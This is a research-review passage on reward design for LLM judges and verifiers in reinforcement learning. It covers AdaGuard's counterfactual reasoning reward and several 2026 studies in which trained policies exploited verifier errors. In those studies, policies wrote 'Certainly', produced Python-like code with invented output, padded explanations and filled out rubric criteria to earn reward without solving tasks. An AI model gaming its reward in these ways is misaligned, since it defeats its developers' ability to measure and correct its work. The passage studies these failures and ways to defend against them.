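Damani and colleagues tested a reward with one fixed threshold. It gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for declining to answer, so a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above one half. The trained model learned whether its chance was above one half but little about how far above or below it was, and its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

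Choosing a threshold later works only if the probabilities are well calibrated for the responses being judged. Before the final correction, programs to which FxAI-DM gave a probability above 0.9 were right only 74% of the time. A user who considers accepting a wrong program three times as bad as rejecting a right one would accept all those programs, although rejecting them would be slightly better. Refitting the correction on 100 labelled programs reduced the calibration error for code from 0.142 to 0.090. Users should therefore check calibration on their own kind of data before setting a threshold.

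### AdaGuard: a larger penalty for errors after reasoning

The penalty for an error can also depend on how the judge made it. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge trained at the bank Capital One to check a user's message against a list of written policies. For each policy, the judge first labels the case easy or hard. It then gives a verdict of "violation" or "compliance", writing out its reasoning first only if it labeled the case hard.

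The basic verdict reward is +1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one after reasoning, and −0.5 for a wrong one without reasoning. Kazemi Rad and colleagues chose the larger penalty to discourage reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict.

On its own, this reward discourages some reasoning that would improve accuracy. Let a be the accuracy of quick verdicts and b the accuracy after reasoning. A quick verdict earns 1.5a − 0.5 on average and a reasoned one earns 2b − 1, so reasoning earns more only when b is above 0.25 + 0.75a. If quick verdicts are right 80% of the time, reasoning has to raise accuracy above 85%, which means eliminating more than a quarter of the errors.

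#### The counterfactual term

For each policy the judge reasons about, the training program also has the same model give a quick verdict. This counterfactual estimates what the judge would have decided without reasoning. The reward depends on both verdicts.

| Reasoned verdict | Quick verdict | Basic reward | Counterfactual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 | +1.5 |
| Right | Right | +1 | +1 if the case is hard, +0.8 if it is easy |
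| Wrong | Wrong | −1 | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 | −1.25 |

The difficulty in the second row comes from three other models, not from the judge's own label. Each model gave 32 verdicts on a case, and the case counts as hard if, for any of the models, fewer than 85% of the verdicts matched that model's majority verdict.

The next table shows how accurate reasoned verdicts must be for reasoning to be worthwhile. The last column assumes that errors in quick and reasoned verdicts are independent.

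| Accuracy of quick verdicts | Basic reward | Counterfactual, hard case | Counterfactual, easy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 64% | 68% |
| 80% | 85% | 82% | 89% |
| 90% | 93% | 91% | 99% |

The counterfactual term therefore corrects most of the bias on hard cases, where reasoning now has to eliminate only a ninth of the errors. It makes the bias worse on easy cases where quick verdicts are fairly accurate. This is partly intentional because reasoning takes time.

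Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, grades the written reasoning, and the grade multiplies the verdict reward. Excellent reasoning that corrects a wrong quick verdict earns up to 2.25. A good grade can't raise the reward when the quick verdict was already right. Otherwise, a well-written but unnecessary rationale could earn up to 1.5, more than the 1 point for a correct quick verdict. A good grade also doesn't reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict.

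#### What the judge learned

In the experiment, the judge trained without the counterfactual term soon reasoned about nearly every policy, although the basic reward alone would be expected to produce too little reasoning. With the term, it reasoned about 25% of policies, or 37% when the reward also included the grades.

The likely cause is a separate reward for the decision to reason. The judge always earns +1 for labelling a case "hard" and reasoning fully. If it labels the case "easy" and answers at once, it earns +1 when the other models found the case easy but −1.5 when they found it hard. Reasoning about every case is therefore the safe choice. About 16% of the training cases were hard, so a judge that never reasoned would earn only 0.6 on average. The counterfactual term corrected this bias towards reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would correct a bias towards answering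 at once.

The reduced reasoning sometimes lowered the F1 score. On policies held out from training, the judge with only the counterfactual term scored 78.1, compared with about 80 for the judges that always reasoned. Adding the grades raised its score to 80.0.

At the end of training, in the cases where the larger of two judges reasoned, reasoning corrected a wrong quick verdict about 23% of the time and changed a right one to wrong 17% of the time. The 23% figure overstates the benefit of reasoning, because two verdicts on an uncertain case often differ by chance. If the quick and reasoned verdicts were each right 60% of the time, independently, 24% of cases would change from wrong to right and 24% from right to wrong. The net gain is a better measure. It was 6 points for the larger judge and only 2 for the smaller one.

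The larger judge's average F1 over six benchmarks was 89.3 when it never reasoned, 89.7 when it always reasoned and 90.3 when it decided when to reason. The average times were 2.6, 11.6 and 7.5 seconds, respectively. Deciding when to reason took about a third less time than always reasoning. It took almost three times as long as never reasoning, and its average was one F1 point higher.

AdaGuard's verdict reward scores a missed violation and a false alarm the same, but its averaging weights them differently. It averages separately over the violated policies and the compliant ones, then gives both averages equal weight. If a message violates three of ten policies, each violated policy counts 7/3 times as much as each compliant one, so the judge should report a violation whenever its probability is above about 30%. If the message violates only one of the ten, the threshold is about 10%. GRPO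 doesn't cancel these weights, because one output covers all ten policies. The thresholds depend on the mix of training cases rather than on how much each error harms the user, and users can't apply a different threshold because the judge doesn't output a probability.

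## What a judge's errors do to the model it trains

Many judges are used to reward another model, the policy, so their errors matter mainly because of what the policy learns from them. A judge's benchmark accuracy doesn't fully predict this effect, as the collapse under RRM-32B showed. In four studies from 2026, policies learned to exploit a verifier's mistakes, while a fifth concludes that cheap, error-prone judges are good enough.

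### Random errors and exploitable errors

Suppose a judge accepts a share a of incorrect responses and rejects a share b of correct ones, purely at random. A response with probability c of being correct then earns on average

a(1 − c) + (1 − b)c = a + (1 − a − b)c.

The expected reward is the ordinary correctness reward, shifted and scaled. As long as the error rates a and b sum to less than 1, a response more likely to be correct still earns more on average, so random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction. If a and b are both 20%, the average advantage of a correct response in an evenly split GRPO group falls from +1 to +0.6.

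An exploitable error depends on something the policy can control. If a judge accepts every answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy can earn full reward by writing that word, and solving the problem adds no further reward.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added both kinds of error to an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then used it to train Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo3 7B. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in one common format also caused only a delay, because the policy switched to another format.

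False accepts did lasting harm to the policy. A checker that accepted near misses was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and learning stalled. A checker that accepted "Certainly" also left the policy at a plateau. Accepting any response that contained "python" made accuracy fall almost to zero, because the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict whether learning would stall or accuracy would collapse.

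False accepts and false rejects affect the policy differently because a false accept lets it earn a reward without solving the problem, while a false reject only withholds a reward. The policy can usually avoid a false reject by giving the correct answer in another form.

### When accepted errors spread

Moya and colleagues analyse false accepts mathematically. They divide responses into correct ones, incorrect ones that the verifier accepts ("hacks"), and rejected ones. In their analysis, the verifier stays fixed and never rejects a correct response, and training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate in infinitely small steps.

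Let g, h and n be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses, and let q be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Their main result is that this share grows exactly when

(h − g) · (g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0.

The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so hacks tend to become self-reinforcing once they are common.

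In the simplest case, the policy chooses among three fixed outputs, one of each kind, each with its own parameter. The condition then becomes −1 + 2q > 0 (calculated here), so hacks' share of accepted responses grows only if it is already more than half. In a language model, all responses share parameters, and the threshold can be lower. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, the share of hacks grew from an initial 30%.

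Correctness can rise even as hacks make up a growing share of accepted responses, because the acceptance rate is rising too. In the simulations, correctness rose when hacks began at 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they began at 30%, and fell throughout when they began at 50%.

Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2 0.5B to replace digits in a sequence, with a verifier that checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint that had those two digits right and the others wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This outcome was likely because the model had first learned from equal numbers of correct and hacking examples. The experiment shows that training can amplify a shortcut the model has already learned, but not how often a model would find one on its own.

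The condition also describes only one moment in training, and the gradients change as the policy learns. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, correctness could also fall in ways the analysis leaves out.

### Measuring the loss against an exact reward

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task that a program can score exactly. The model being trained explains why a set of access-control rules allowed or blocked an action, citing features such as the user's role. There are ten features and 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every smallest set of features that settles the decision. The true score is an F1 score for the cited features against these sets, minus penalties for excess length and for stating the wrong decision.

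They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact score and with several degraded versions of it, then tested it on 96 decisions under rules it hadn't seen. The model scored 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Reward during training | True score afterwards | Features cited, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
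| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |
| Rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 |
| Each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.821 | 4.7 to 3.8 |
| Each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
| Right decision only | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Relevant features included | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Cited features sufficient for the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |

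The last two rewards don't penalise irrelevant features, so the policy learned to pad its explanations with them. In one run with the sufficiency reward, the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the reward was 0.940 on the same test.

The incomplete rules did little or no harm, even though their scores were far too low. In training they gave an average of about 0.5 to explanations whose true score was above 0.8. They still ranked explanations almost correctly, and GRPO cancels errors shared by a whole group. The language model also ranked well, preferring the worse of two explanations 9% of the time, compared with 21% for the sufficiency reward in a similar test.

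Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that optimistic verifiers, which they define as those that overestimate quality on average, do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of ranking error, after discounting steps that give no learning signal. Without that adjustment, random noise looks just as harmful. Misreading each feature 15% of the time reduced performance by 0.21 points compared with the exact reward, and the sufficiency reward reduced it by 0.22. But with ten features, that noise affects about 80% of explanations, making it much heavier than a 15% error rate in verdicts.

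The size of the damage also varied a lot. In ten repetitions with other software and settings, the sufficiency reward always did worse than the exact one, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 points. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. The evidence that such rewards cause padding is therefore much stronger than any estimate of how much damage it does.

### Grading with rubrics

For open-ended requests, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it marks as met or unmet. The two studies that seem to conflict most both use rubrics.

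In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Before training, the weak grader agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed with the panel on 92% of each.

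At checkpoints 25 steps apart, they counted the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit but every panel member rejected.

| Grader | Medical credits rejected | Science credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no trend | 19% to 28%, no trend |

Some of these rejections would occur without any exploitation. The policy writes new responses at every checkpoint, so ordinary grading mistakes fall on different criteria each time and count as new credits. The flat rate of 15% to 21% is therefore weak evidence that the policy exploited the strong grader. There is better evidence that it exploited the weak grader, because its reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with the weak grader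 peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader improved until the end of training.

Making a judge more accurate does not fix flaws in the rubric, because the judge still applies the rubric as written. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without one. Without the rubric, it rated the trained policy's responses higher for completeness but lower for accuracy, relevance and especially conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards a response for including something, so the policy could raise its score by adding material.

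In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with up to twelve graders. They used medical questions from HealthBench and, for the 8B model, finance and legal questions from PRBench. Three frontier models scored the results with the rubrics. The table shows the results for six of the graders on the hard medical questions.

| Grader | Grader's accuracy (%) | 8B policy | 1.7B policy |
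|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Gemma 4 26B, the best cheap grader, came within one point of the best grader on average across the medical, finance and legal tests. It costs about $0.45 per thousand medical tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference judges. But nobody trained a policy with Opus, so the study doesn't show that Gemma is as good.

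Grader accuracy matters more than the title suggests. Across eleven of the twelve graders, accuracy correlates at 0.86 with the 8B policy's score on the hard medical questions (calculated here from the published figures). Without LFM2, the weakest grader, the correlation is 0.67. Across all twelve it is 0.35, because the twelfth, Qwen3 8B, was almost as accurate as Gemma 4 26B, yet policies of every size scored lower after training with it than before. Plesner and colleagues could not explain this result. Qwen3 8B had failed to answer on 8% of criteria in an earlier test, so it may have failed more often on long responses and thereby discouraged policies from writing them.

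In an exploratory analysis, Plesner and colleagues tested which properties of a grader predict the policy's score, controlling for the policy's size, the subject, the test split and the reference judge. Accuracy added 0.165 to the explained variance and self-consistency (agreement between repeated gradings) added 0.002, compared with 0.255 for knowing which grader was used. These fits exclude the Qwen3 8B grader, reuse the same training runs many times, and have not been tested on new graders.

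### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how quality was measured. Plesner and colleagues scored every policy with a rubric, so they could not have detected the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found when the panel judged without one. One sign that it may have occurred is that, with every grader, average responses to the finance and legal questions grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. Plesner and colleagues did not test specifically for reward hacking.

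The studies also differ in training time, with Plesner and colleagues stopping after about 100 steps on the medical questions and 50 on the others. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak grader, the HealthBench score was still rising at step 100 and peaked at step 200. The step counts are roughly comparable if that run ended near step 450, because each step would then have used about 140 prompts, compared with 120 in Plesner and colleagues' runs. A grader that seems good enough after 100 steps may therefore prove inadequate by step 400.

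The graders' error rates are harder to compare across the two studies. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the reference judges on 92% of medical criteria in one study and 82% in the other, so GPT-4o-mini's 83% doesn't show that it belongs among the better graders that Plesner and colleagues tested. Neither study used random errors, so tolerance of random noise can't explain why weak graders worked. Their errors may have been hard to exploit in so few training steps.

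Weak policies may be easier to derail, while stronger ones are better able to exploit a judge's errors. When trained with LFM2, a judge whose accuracy was close to chance, the 8B policy still improved on the hard medical questions, but the 1.7B policy collapsed to responses about one token long. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, a model padded its explanations harmfully only after extra preparation had raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that wrongly credited criteria rose by about the same amount at three model sizes from 7B to 32B.

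Whether false accepts do more harm than false rejects depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose the policy solves a problem 90% of the time. Under GRPO, rejecting a random 20% of correct answers weakens the average push towards correct answers by 47%, but accepting a random 20% of incorrect answers weakens it by only 12% (calculated here for large groups). On a problem the policy solves 10% of the time, the figures are reversed. This may explain why a study cited by Arunkumar and colleagues found random false rejects more damaging on GSM8K, where the questions are easy.

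With real judges, false accepts seem to be more dangerous than false rejects. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on problems whose answers are objects such as matrices and equations. The policy's average score rose from 13.3 to 31.8 when GPT-OSS-120B checked answers against the key, but fell to 9.5 when a small specialised verifier checked them. On a test of difficult comparisons, the small verifier agreed with people 83% of the time and made nearly three false accepts for every false reject (calculated from its precision and recall). The same two verifiers trained almost equally good policies on a dataset with mostly numerical answers, so the harm appeared only where answers were hard to check. GPT-OSS-120B also made fewer errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the harm came from the type of errors or their number.

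Plesner and colleagues' fits for the 8B policy support the same conclusion. The false-accept rate added about 0.04 to the explained variance and the false-reject rate added 0.011, both small compared with the 0.434 for the grader's identity.

### What to reward in a judge

More accurate graders usually trained better policies, which gives some support to the binary correctness reward. A reward for consistency alone has much less support, because a grader's self-consistency predicted little about the quality of the policy it trained. But self-consistency was measured across repeated gradings, so this finding doesn't cover agreement after two responses swap places.

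The binary reward treats an exploitable false accept like any other error, so the choice of training examples matters a great deal. Under standard GRPO, a larger penalty for false accepts would not help a pointwise judge, and neither would other unequal error penalties. Developers can instead add incorrect responses that tend to fool judges to the training data. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a third of the weak and strong graders' wrong credits went to responses that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. Another fifth went to responses that were on topic but did not make the required point. Developers can easily produce both kinds of response for training.

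A judge can also be trained on responses sampled from the policy it will reward, as in J1's successor, which Whitehouse and colleagues call J1-as-RM or RLLM. The judge then rewards the policy by comparing several of its responses to the same prompt. This suits GRPO, which depends more on a good ranking than on calibrated scores. Aggarwal and colleagues report that this judge trained better policies than judges trained on other models' responses, or than GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model used without further training. They also report better results than with conventional reward models or rule-based checkers on mathematics, physics and instruction following. But the judge finishes training before the policy starts, so its examples don't include errors that the policy first makes later.

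Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment is also relevant to judges that give reasons, because its policy, like such a judge, had to state a decision and explain it. Rewarding only the decision did not improve the explanations, and 137 of 150 steps provided no learning signal. Rewarding relevant reasons without penalising irrelevant ones led the policy to pad its explanations. R-Align's reward likewise doesn't penalise true but unimportant reasons. A penalty for irrelevant reasons, like the precision part of the exact score, should reduce the incentive to pad.

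Developers also need correctness labels while the policy trains, because every judge will have exploitable errors. Moya and colleagues added a correction that makes the policy less likely to give responses that the judge accepted but an audit found wrong. On the digit task, auditing a quarter of accepted responses raised the policy's final correctness from 2.2% to 95.2%. The audit labels were always correct, whereas experts grading proofs or essays would make some mistakes.
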